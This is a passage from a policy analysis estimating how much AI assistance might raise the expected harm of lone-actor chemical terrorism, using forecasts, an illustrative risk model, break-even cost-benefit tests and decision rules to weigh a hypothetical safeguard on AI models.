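The 77 forecasters had also predicted the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. After learning that AI had not raised the share of novices who finished, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Virologists had predicted the trial results least accurately. They expected 30 per cent of novices to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it, but both real figures were below 7 per cent. The groups were small,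 but this is a reason not to rely only on technical specialists, who may forget how hard their work is for a beginner. The chemistry experts who graded attack plans for Gupta and colleagues may also have underestimated that difficulty.

Parry and colleagues also asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median outbreak forecast was 0.7 per cent, up from the original 0.3 per cent, so the forecast risk slightly more than doubled when AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. One reason is that the question also covered laboratory accidents, which novices' skills hardly affect. If accidents made up half of the original 0.3 per cent and stayed the same, the forecast risk of a deliberate outbreak would have risen from 0.15 to 0.55 per cent, nearly fourfold.

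### A general method, tested on cyberattacks

A single forecast cannot show which part of an attack people disagree about. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the French non-profit SaferAI, therefore links test scores to the separate parts of the calculation, in six steps:

1. Analysts choose a few scenarios to represent a whole field of risk, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
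2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the harm from a success.
3. They estimate these values for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. They choose indicators, usually benchmarks, that show how capable an AI model is at the relevant tasks.
5. Experts estimate what each value would become if a model reached a given score.
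6. A computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges, many thousands of times, and produces a range for the total harm.

The fifth step produces a table that others can reuse. When a developer releases a new model, an assessor can look up its score in the table and update the risk estimate without questioning the experts again.

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each and ranked the tasks by difficulty. Experts then estimated how likely an attacker would be to complete each step using a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

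In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of the time increased expected damage. Across the scenarios as a whole, models that could solve every benchmark task would increase it significantly further. Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. They selected scenarios where they expected AI to help, so the increase in seven of nine does not mean that AI makes most cyberattacks more damaging. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

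Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts. In the scenario assessed both ways, the models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, and their uncertainty ranges were narrower. An assessor who replaced experts with language models would therefore tend to get a lower total estimate of harm and an unduly narrow range.

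SaferAI intends the method to cover chemical weapons, but chemical attacks would be harder to assess than cybercrime. Cybercrime is common enough to provide data for the third step, while only about a dozen ideological chemical plots are recorded each year. Much of a chemical attack also lacks benchmarks. Murray and colleagues had no suitable test of how well AI deceives people, so they used scores on technical security tasks instead. Someone assessing chemical attacks would have a similar problem with delivery and avoiding the police, because a chemistry test measures neither.

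The first step can also fail if analysts don't think of the scenario that eventually happens. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the central limitation of current risk analysis and warns against inferring future risks only from past experience. It proposes that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios before assigning probabilities. This limitation matters less for chemical attacks, which have a history, than for wholly new dangers, but a model based on that history would still miss a new kind of attacker or method.

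Some assessors don't use numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how conflicts other than those between great powers could affect terrorism. It uses the same three terms as the expected-harm formula (attempts, success and severity) but rates the effect on each in words. For example, it rates an increase in all three from AI-enabled coordination as a "realistic possibility". These ratings express how likely an increase is, but not whether it would be 10 per cent or tenfold.

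### The same calculation for a chemical attack

None of these works estimates how much AI changes the yearly probability of a chemical attack. Righetti leaves chemical weapons out, the forecasters answered questions about epidemics, and the US government keeps the results of its own chemical assessment secret.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. These predictions are useful for choosing which scenarios to model, but they do not give a yearly probability, and nobody can fully check them until an attack takes place.

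The example below adapts Righetti's structure to chemistry, using invented inputs. It covers lone actors with an ideological motive. Its central values are loosely based on the historical record, and its ranges are guesses chosen to show how the calculation behaves.

In the historical record, slightly more than one individual a year pursued chemical weapons, and about a fifth of them used one. About 5 per cent of all uses, mostly by groups, caused at least 100 casualties. In a database that Righetti cites, 21 of 82 individuals (26 per cent) obtained a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

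| Input | Central value | Range | Expected casualties a year across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | 20 million | 10–40 million | 1.5–6 |
| People per million who try in a year | 0.05 | 0.005–0.5 | 0.3–30 |
| Share of those who obtain or make an agent | 25% | 10–50% | 1.2–6 |
| Share of those who release it without being stopped | 80% | 50–95% | 1.9–3.6 |
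| Share of releases with at least 100 casualties | 5% | 1–20% | 0.6–12 |
| Average casualties in such an attack | 300 | 200–1,000 | 2–10 |

With every input at its central value, one person a year tries, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of causing at least 100 casualties. That is an average of one mass-casualty attack per century, or 3 expected casualties a year. Smaller attacks would add a little. The last column shows how the total changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their central values.

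The share of people who try has the largest effect on the total, changing it a hundredfold, followed by the share of releases that cause mass casualties, which changes it twentyfold. Because the inputs are multiplied together, the one with the widest relative range always changes the result most, so the table ranks the inputs by how uncertain they are. A laboratory trial would narrow the range in the third row, which changes the total only fivefold.

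If the six inputs vary independently and each range is treated as a 90 per cent interval of a lognormal distribution, the total has a median of about 3 casualties a year, a mean of about 18 and a 90 per cent range from 0.14 to 66. The number of people who try accounts for more than half of the variation, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The record of past attacks can rule out part of this range. At the high end, lone actors would cause a mass-casualty chemical attack about every seven or eight years. That is more than a third of the recorded rate for all attackers, even though groups carried out most of the known attacks. Values near the top are therefore hard to believe, and removing them would also lower the mean. Righetti could not make the same check, because no terrorist has caused an epidemic.

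### Adding AI to the chemical model

Suppose a trial shows, as in Righetti's scenario, that AI enables 10 more people in every hundred to obtain or make an agent. The third input rises from 25 to 35 per cent, and expected harm rises from 3 to 4.2 casualties a year, or to 8.4 if twice as many people also try. In Righetti's model, the same 10-point gain made graduates 11 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, because their success rate without AI was 1 per cent. Converting a test result into a change in risk therefore requires knowing the success rate before AI.

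That rate depends on the weapon. The historical figures describe mostly crude attacks, which are fairly easy to carry out but rarely hurt many people. Suppose everyone who tries chooses an agent that is harder to make. Only 1 per cent can make it, but 20 per cent of releases cause mass casualties. Expected harm is then about 0.5 casualties a year, much less than with the crude method. If AI raises the share who can make the agent to 11 per cent, expected harm rises to 5.3 casualties a year, compared with 4.2 if the crude method has the same 10-point gain.

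With AI, the difficult agent goes from being the less dangerous choice to the more dangerous one. An assessor who based every input on past attacks would miss this change, because few lone actors in the record had any prospect of succeeding with the harder method. Assuming that AI moves everyone to the harder method would be the opposite error, because lone actors have tended to choose what they believe they can manage.

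Replacing the historical success rates with expert judgement changes the total more than either AI scenario does. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, technical experts gave the chemistry plans an 11 per cent chance of causing mass casualties. With one attempt a year, that figure would raise expected casualties from 3 to 33 a year. The experts' estimate was probably far too high, but the difference shows how easily a questionable input can outweigh the effect the assessor is trying to measure.

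### Why the total is so much smaller than for an epidemic

In the chemical example, the chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1 per cent a year, compared with 0.15 per cent for an epidemic in Righetti's model. But the chemical attacks cause 3 expected casualties a year, while Righetti's median for epidemics is 2,000 deaths a year. If one in thirty of the chemical casualties died, epidemics would cause about 20,000 times as many expected deaths as chemical attacks.

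Almost all of this gap comes from the size of each event, because a chemical does not multiply after its release. If every mass-casualty attack in the example were as large as the highest estimates for the Tokyo subway attack, with 5,000 casualties, expected harm would rise to only 50 casualties a year. Even if lone actors carried out a mass-casualty attack of average size every year, the total would be 300 casualties a year.

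Righetti reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons that do not spread. He calculates that expected deaths would exceed 1,000 a year only if there were more than ten attacks annually, each killing over 100 people, and he doubts that attacks could continue at that rate once societies began to respond. For a contagious virus, a half-percentage-point increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 300,000 people adds 1,500 expected deaths a year.

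The same relative increase in risk therefore adds very different amounts of harm. Righetti's AI scenario multiplies the probability of an epidemic by seven and adds 12,000 deaths a year to his median estimate. In the chemical attack example, multiplying the probability by seven would add 18 casualties a year.

The limit on casualties also affects which AI capabilities matter. When Righetti adds AI that can help discover more dangerous viruses, the yearly probability rises only from 1.05 to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because each epidemic becomes deadlier. A new poison could be deadlier than existing ones, but it would still harm only the people it reached. For chemical attacks, AI that makes them more frequent or more likely to succeed would therefore probably add more expected harm than AI that invents new agents.

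## Choosing a response when probabilities are tiny and uncertain

An assessor who accepts the invented estimate for lone actors, a 1 per cent chance each year of a mass-casualty chemical attack, still has to decide how much to spend on preventing one. Suppose a safeguard on AI models costs $50 million a year and cancels AI's entire effect on these attacks, keeping the yearly chance at 1 per cent. Without the safeguard, AI raises that chance to 1.4 per cent if the same number of people try, or to 2.8 per cent if twice as many do. An average attack causes 300 casualties, including ten deaths.

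### The case for acting on expected harm

The expected-harm formula implies that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) names this principle and compares warnings about AI with those engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986.

The paper argues that the lack of objective probabilities for harm from AI is a common problem in risk management. The shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to work with imprecise, disputed figures based on expert judgement. They cannot avoid this by waiting for better numbers, because doing nothing is also a choice.

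Governments have a further reason to act, which the US Food and Drug Administration gave in 2016 when it required food companies to guard against deliberate contamination. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it has too little incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost society far more. If a company worth $1 billion faces a 0.1 per cent chance of an attack that does $50 billion in damage, its expected loss is at most $1 million, while society's is $50 million. The argument is weaker for a large AI developer that could afford to pay for the damage from a chemical attack, unless victims could not prove that its model had helped.

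### Break-even analysis

Assessors who can't estimate how much a measure would reduce risk can still calculate how much it would need to. National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) quotes the White House budget office's advice to use this "break-even" method when agencies cannot put a value on important benefits. For a measure that prevents attacks, the calculation is:

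**required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost of the measure ÷ loss from one attack**

If an attack would cost $5 billion, a $50 million safeguard has to cut the yearly probability of an attack by one percentage point to break even. Whether it does depends on how many people would try. If AI does not attract more attackers, the safeguard cuts the probability by only 0.4 points, which saves an expected $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of people who try, the safeguard cuts the probability by 1.8 points and saves an expected $90 million a year.

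FDA's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* is a published example. The agency estimated that its rule would cost food producers about $376 million a year, but had too little information to estimate how many attacks it would prevent. It calculated the break-even point for three kinds of attack instead:

| Attack prevented | Assumed harm | Benefit of preventing one | Break-even point |
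|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to past food tampering in the US | 50 illnesses | $10 million | 37 a year |
| As harmful as a major accidental outbreak | 1,000 illnesses, 10 deaths | $219 million | 1.7 a year |
| Catastrophic terrorism | 100,000 illnesses, 5,000 deaths | $133 billion | One every 350 years |

For the benefits in the last two rows, the FDA assumed that half of the attackers it stopped would attack something else and do half as much damage. It designed the rule for the third kind of attack, which had never happened.

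LaTourrette and Willis (2007) write in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that break-even analysis shows "what a regulation needs to achieve, not what it actually will achieve". They studied a rule on identity documents at US land borders, using an insurance industry model that put expected losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would break even if it reduced those losses by 7 to 13 per cent. If the true risk were half as large, the required percentage reduction would double.

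The requirement is easier to judge as a share of the total risk. If AI does not attract more attackers, expected losses without the safeguard are $70 million a year. The safeguard would have to prevent 71 per cent of those losses to break even, but AI accounts for only 29 per cent of them.

### How fear and disruption change the result

Deaths and injuries account for only a small part of the assumed $5 billion loss. The FDA valued each death at $9 million and each serious illness at $50,000. At those values, a chemical attack with 10 deaths and 290 injuries does about $105 million of harm, or 2 per cent of $5 billion. The rest would have to come from lost business, clean-up, fear and political reaction.

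| Losses counted | Loss from one attack | Required cut in yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries only | $105 million | 48 percentage points |
| A typical estimate for the 2004 Madrid or 2005 London bombings | $2.5 billion | 2 points |
| A high estimate for the same bombings | $5 billion | 1 point |
| The 11 September attacks | $200 billion | 0.025 points |

The figures for past attacks come from *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014). The Madrid bombings killed 191 commuters and the London bombings killed 52, so even the figure in the second row may be too high for an attack that kills ten.

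A small chance of an extreme reaction also matters. If one chemical attack in a hundred caused $200 billion of political and economic disruption on top of the usual $5 billion, the average loss would rise to $7 billion, and the required cut would fall from 1 to about 0.7 percentage points. The choice of which losses to count made a larger difference to the FDA's estimate. Its rule had to prevent one catastrophic attack every 350 years, but the figure would have been one every 100 years if the FDA had counted only health effects.

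Nobody knows how much fear a chemical attack would cause today. CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, reported a survey about a hypothetical radioactive "dirty bomb" in the financial district of Los Angeles. Forty-one per cent of respondents said they would still not shop or eat there six months later, and workers would want 25 per cent more pay to return. People may not behave as they predict, and a poison that disperses might leave less stigma than radiation. By contrast, Mueller and Stewart find that the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, a Texas army base, which killed 13 people, caused little wider fear or economic loss.

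### Does probability neglect exaggerate the danger?

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that people with strong emotions about an outcome focus on how bad it is and give too little attention to how likely it is. He thinks that fear often leads governments to spend too much on unlikely dangers. Someone who strongly disliked risk might reasonably pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $900. Paying $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of the same loss would be a mistake, because the loss is a hundred times less likely.

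Sunstein cites experiments by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which differences in probability had relatively little effect on people's choices when the outcome aroused strong feelings. Voters who react this way can push a government into extensive regulation of an unlikely danger. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) adds that terrorists exploit this tendency, creating fear that may greatly exceed the expected harm.

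Chemical weapons are an obvious candidate for this mistake, but Sunstein's argument supports using expected harm, since the formula requires an assessor to state the probability. Sunstein notes that people sometimes neglect probability in the other direction too, treating a risk as zero when it is far from trivial over a lifetime. A 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack, which may sound negligible, amounts to a 39 per cent chance of at least one attack in 50 years.

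It is harder to decide whether an assessor should count the cost of exaggerated fear. In *Behavioral economic consequences of disasters*, Rose argues for including it because preventing a disaster also prevents the economic losses that fear would cause. A shop that closes because its customers are frightened loses money even if they have overestimated the danger.

Avoiding overreaction to attacks, as well as preventing them, can reduce those losses. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, call avoiding overreaction by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure and point out that voters have often accepted a restrained response. If a public information campaign could cut the loss from an attack from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, the safeguard on AI models would have to lower the yearly probability of an attack by two percentage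 points to break even. Even if AI doubles the number of attackers, the safeguard lowers that probability by only 1.8 points.

### Does counterterrorism spending pass the test?

Mueller and Stewart applied a cost-benefit test to the increase of about $75 billion in yearly US domestic counterterrorism spending after 2001. Their method uses the loss from a successful attack, its likelihood, the share of the risk that the spending removes, and the cost of the spending. They assumed, generously, that older measures and public vigilance already removed 45 per cent of the risk and that the new spending removed another 50 per cent.

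On those assumptions, the increase would break even only if, without counterterrorism, the country would suffer 300 attacks a year like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, 30 a year like the London bombings, or three attacks as large as 11 September every four years. The new spending would have to prevent half of them. Recorded violence has been far below this level. Mueller and Stewart found 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States in the twelve years after 2001, and these terrorists killed 19 people.

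The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, reached a similar result by counting only deaths. It valued each life saved from terrorism at $15 million, following a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. At that value, domestic counterterrorism would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. Islamist, far-right and racist terrorists together had killed about 12 or 13 people a year since 2001.

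Security spending may be the reason few people died. Mueller and Stewart accept that more plots would have succeeded without it, but doubt that many would have done $500 million of damage. They also note that few plots occurred in the months after 11 September, before most of the new security was in place. Some successes may have been kept secret, but they observe that the police usually publicise the plots they stop.

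Their conclusion is persuasive for the $75 billion as a whole. Because attack sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, a decade without a large attack can be misleading, but the spending would still have to prevent an attack the size of 11 September about every two years and eight months to justify its cost.

The result does not necessarily hold for cheaper measures. Mueller and Stewart judge that stronger cockpit doors pass the test, and they think the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget might too, since it would need to prevent only one attack the size of 11 September every 60 years. A $50 million measure would need to prevent only one every 4,000 years.

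By the Cato Institute's method, however, the safeguard on AI models is far too expensive for the deaths it prevents. If AI does not attract more attackers, the safeguard prevents 1.2 expected casualties a year, including 0.04 deaths. That works out to $1.25 billion per life saved, more than 80 times the $15 million limit. The case for such a safeguard therefore depends almost entirely on preventing injuries and indirect losses, or on AI attracting many more attackers.

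### Threats that compete for attention

Spending on one danger can also draw attention away from others. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that imagined attacks with AI-enabled biological weapons dominate the headlines while Russia continues to use chemical weapons in Ukraine. They describe a recurring cycle in the United States. After 2001, speculation by people from other fields drowned out the specialists. Policymakers lost interest when no such weapons were found after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and chemical attacks in Syria later forced them to improvise.

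They are right that a scenario can be possible without being likely enough to guide policy. But they do not measure how much attention AI scenarios have taken from state weapons, and their own account gives another reason that state weapons are neglected. The US government has closed advisory bodies, cut expert staff and ended regular conferences on these weapons, and dropping the AI scenarios would not restore them. An AI developer also can't do much to stop Russia's army, so money it saved on safeguards would not necessarily go to that problem.

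Arnold and Mauroni propose collecting better evidence. They report that the US government stopped funding START's CBRN database in 2024, leaving the team without the resources to maintain it, and they suggest that AI companies could pay for it.

If an assessor considers the safeguard's two cases, savings of $20 million and $90 million a year, equally likely, such evidence could be worth up to $15 million a year. The average saving is $55 million, so buying the safeguard gains an average of $5 million a year after its $50 million cost. If research could show which case was true, the assessor would buy the safeguard only in the second, and the average gain would rise to $20 million a year. A database of past plots could not fully settle which case is true, but $15 million a year is large compared with the cost of a small research team.

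AI-assisted bombings and shootings also compete with chemical attacks for attention. Brobst, writing for Breaking Defense, calls such conventional attacks the most likely way for AI to help terrorists kill. He argues that knowledge, planning and logistics largely explain why some attacks kill far more people than others of the same kind. For example, the 2015 San Bernardino shooting killed 14 people, while Islamic State's attacks in Paris the same year killed 130. He wants AI developers to give conventional threats about as much weight as CBRN weapons, and to consider how likely each threat is as well as how bad it could be.

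The expected-harm formula supports him on the size of the threat. Terrorists kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. If the figure were 2,000 and AI raised it by 0.1 per cent, that would add two deaths a year, compared with 0.04 from the chemical attacks in the case where AI does not attract more attackers.

Whether developers should move money from chemical safeguards to conventional ones depends on how much harm each extra dollar would prevent. Brobst's proposals include restrictions on translating technical manuals and designing replacement parts, which many people do for ordinary reasons. Such restrictions could hinder legitimate users more than a narrow block on help with chemical weapons would.

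### When the estimate itself may be wrong

A very low probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. To get the actual probability, the reader has to add the chance that the reasoning is flawed:

**P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)**

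Suppose a report puts the yearly chance of an attack at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious error, and that the risk would be 1 per cent if it did. The possibility that the report is sound contributes almost one in a million to the reader's overall estimate. The possibility of a serious error contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million. The total is about eleven in a million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of error.

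An error rate of one in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though patients' lives depend on correct calculations.

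Ord and colleagues recommend judging separately whether the theory is adequate, the model fits the problem and the calculations are correct. Terrorism assessments can fail in each of these ways. The theory might treat attackers as if they did not adapt, the model might omit a route to an attack, or someone might make a mathematical mistake, as the US government did in its biological assessment. If the chances of these failures were 0.5, 5 and 1 per cent, the argument would have about a 6 per cent chance of being flawed. If the risk were 1 per cent when the argument is flawed, the estimate of one in a million would rise to about 640 in a million.

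Errors could also make the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but when an estimate is close to zero, almost every other possible value is higher.

Any argument might be flawed, but a second, independent one helps a great deal. If each of the two had a one in 1,000 chance of error, both would be wrong only one time in a million, and the total probability would fall back to about 1.01 in a million. Real assessments of chemical terrorism are seldom this independent, because they rely on the same databases and often the same experts.

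This correction affects the estimated level of risk more than the estimated change in risk. Suppose AI raises the report's estimate from one to two in a million. With the allowance for error, the total rises from about eleven to twelve in a million, which is an increase of 9 per cent rather than a doubling. The absolute increase, which determines how much harm AI adds, is still one in a million. The correction would change this increase only if the flaw concerned AI's effect, for example if the assessor had overlooked a step that AI makes much easier.

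The stakes must also be high for a tiny increase in probability to matter. Ord and colleagues note that an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, but the same extra chance of a house fire does not. Raising the annual probability of a disaster by ten in a million adds 10,000 expected deaths a year if the disaster would kill a billion people. For a chemical attack with 300 casualties, the same increase adds 0.003 expected casualties a year. If the attack would cost $5 billion, it also adds $50,000 a year in expected costs.

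### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Expected harm can become unusable as a measure if losses have no upper limit. For example, a list of possible disasters might start with a 1 per cent chance of 100 deaths, a 0.1 per cent chance of 1,000 and a 0.01 per cent chance of 10,000, and continue in the same pattern. Each entry adds one expected death, so the total depends only on where the list ends.

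The economist Martin Weitzman found a more general version of this problem in a 2009 paper on climate change. His "dismal theorem" combines two ideas: the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing, and limited evidence leaves extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. If the value of a dollar in a catastrophe grows faster than the catastrophe's probability shrinks, society should be willing to give up almost everything to protect itself. An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the possible loss, but the answer then depends on the cap. Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about people's preferences and the shape of the probability distribution.

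Philosophers call a related problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. If tiny probabilities count, anyone who describes a big enough disaster can seemingly justify any precaution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

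The better reply for chemical attacks is that their harm is limited. Even if an attack caused as many as 5,000 casualties, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of it would add only 0.005 expected casualties a year. Spending $50 million a year at that probability would be justified only if an attack would cost at least $50 trillion. Weitzman's argument does not apply either, because no chemical attack by a lone actor would leave a whole society with almost nothing.

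The limit applies to the poison but not to the political response, which could include a war or the loss of civil liberties. But even a reaction that cost $1 trillion would add only $1 million a year to the expected cost if its annual probability were one in a million. Justifying a large expense therefore requires arguing that such a reaction is reasonably likely, not just that it would be terrible.

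### Other decision rules

Some analysts doubt that expected values are useful when probabilities are so uncertain. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls this a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis and notes that decision science has no agreed way to handle uncertain catastrophes. The table evaluates the $50 million safeguard using several alternatives to expected value, assuming that an attack costs $5 billion.

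| Rule | What it requires | Result for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Savings exceed the cost | Reject if AI attracts no more attackers; adopt if it doubles them |
| Tolerability, individual risk | Each person's risk of death is low enough | No need to act |
| Tolerability, large accidents | Events with many deaths are rare enough | Act |
| Strong precaution | Avoid any action that might cause serious harm | No answer |
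| Least bad outcome | The worst thing that could happen is as mild as possible | Reject |
| Least bad expected loss | The highest plausible expected loss is as low as possible | Adopt |

Safety regulators often divide risks into three bands. They forbid the highest, accept the lowest, and require companies to reduce anything in between unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In its 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treated a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable for an individual. Even if every attack in the example took place in a country of 70 million people, each person's yearly risk of death would be about one in 500 million with AI at the lower level, so this test requires no action.

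For accidents that kill many people, regulators plot the number of deaths against the yearly frequency of accidents at least that deadly. The resulting curve has the same form as Kaplan and Garrick's risk curves, with an added line marking the limit of tolerable risk. The British guidance set one point on that line by treating an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A Dutch criterion was stricter about large accidents, requiring one with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer.

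If one in ten of the chemical attacks killed at least 50 people, such an attack would happen about once in 1,000 years without AI. That is already more frequent than the British limit allows, but the limit was meant for a single industrial site. A country with 1,000 sites exactly at the limit would average one major accident every five years.

It may be fairer to treat an AI model as the site and count only the risk it adds. In the lower case, AI adds one attack with at least 50 deaths every 2,500 years, which still exceeds the limit. If ten models each added a tenth of that risk, each would add one such attack every 25,000 years, and none would exceed the limit, although their combined risk would. A tolerability limit for each model therefore has the same weakness as marginal risk.

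In its strong form, the precautionary principle opposes any action that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein objects that this rules out every option, including doing nothing. For example, leaving AI models unrestricted might help a poisoner, but restricting them might cause a death by keeping safety information from a doctor or factory worker.

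A weaker version of the precautionary principle, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. That is sensible, but someone still has to work out whether a safeguard is cost-effective.

**Minimising the worst case.** The maximin rule picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. It ignores probabilities, which can lead to strange decisions. The worst result is a very large chemical attack with or without the safeguard, but with it the public would also have paid $50 million, so the rule rejects the safeguard. If the safeguard instead made only the very largest attacks impossible, the rule would justify paying almost any price for it, even if those attacks had a one in a billion chance.

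Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, a terrible idea for regulation in general but finds it attractive under four conditions. In the first two, the worst case is either fairly likely or extremely bad, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would already support preventing it, so maximin adds little. The third is a heavy tail, and the fourth is that nobody can assign probabilities at all. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, returns to the fourth condition and calls part of his essay a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

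Assessors of chemical attacks have some evidence about the probabilities. They can use the historical record to limit how often such attacks could plausibly happen, though not to tell how many more people would attempt one because of AI. Brown and Cox's robust optimisation suits this situation better, because it still uses probabilities but considers a range of them. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is $70 million or $140 million a year, depending on how many people attempt an attack. With it, the total is $100 million in either case, including the cost of the safeguard. The highest figure is lower with the safeguard, so an assessor following this rule would adopt it.

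The result still depends on the upper limit the assessor sets for the range. If the highest plausible yearly chance of an attack were 1.8 per cent instead of 2.8, the expected loss without the safeguard would be at most $90 million, and the assessor would reject the safeguard under the same rule.

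## How AI developers and lawmakers set thresholds for chemical risk

A decision rule needs an estimate of how much risk AI adds, but AI companies rarely publish one. They rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. The company tests each new model, judges whether it has reached the threshold, and applies the stronger safeguards if it has. Developers and lawmakers consider expected harm earlier, when they choose which dangers to test for and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

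### Anthropic's argument for acting on a modest increase

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the fullest public version of this reasoning. It starts by noting that individuals and small groups with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder. Chemical or biological weapons could greatly increase casualties, and a sufficiently capable model could raise novices to the level of experts. Anthropic accepts that attacks with these weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties. It cites Righetti's epidemic model to argue that AI could still make them materially more likely, though with considerable uncertainty.

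In line with the expected-harm formula, Anthropic concludes that even a "relatively modest (but nontrivial)" increase in the risk of a chemical attack should be a high priority. It adds that robust defences against chemical weapons are hard to build and that an attack may come without early warning.

Anthropic left radiological and nuclear weapons out of the analysis because access to materials limits them more than knowledge does. It included chemical weapons, although the OPCW's working group found that materials and equipment have historically limited their illegal production too. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion therefore partly applies to chemical weapons.

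Between biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It thinks chemical weapons are less likely to cause a catastrophe of similar size, because attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks. Authorities would then have a chance to detect them before the total harm became catastrophic.

### How many chemical attacks make a catastrophe?

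The answer depends on where the threshold is set. The table uses the average attack from the previous section, with 300 casualties, ten deaths and a total loss of $5 billion. It assumes that 41 of the injured are seriously hurt, for a total of 51 people dead or seriously injured. The COVID-19 figures are among the estimates that Anthropic cites.

| Definition of catastrophe | Average chemical attacks needed |
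|---|---|
| California and New York law: more than 50 dead or seriously injured | 1 |
| OpenAI: thousands dead or gravely injured (taken as 2,000) | 40 |
| As costly as COVID-19: $13.8 trillion in lost output | 2,760 |
| As deadly as COVID-19: at least 7 million deaths | 700,000 |

Anthropic is right that one chemical attack would not cause a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19, but one attack of average size would count as a catastrophe under California law. Anthropic does not use California's definition, so a "very low" catastrophic risk in its report does not mean that the risk of attacks covered by the law is also very low.

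The argument about detection is strongest for a single attacker. If the police had a 10 per cent chance of catching someone after each attack, only about 1.6 per cent of attackers would reach a fortieth. Detection would still come too late for the victims of the first attack. The argument is weaker for 40 strangers who each attack once, because arresting one does not stop the others, and a widely available chatbot could help each of them separately.

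Even so, expected harm supports ranking chemical weapons below biological ones. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1 per cent yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. One per cent of the $13.8 trillion in lost output alone is $138 billion. Chemical attacks costing $5 billion each would have to happen about 28 times a year to match that, but mass-casualty chemical attacks have historically happened about once every three years.

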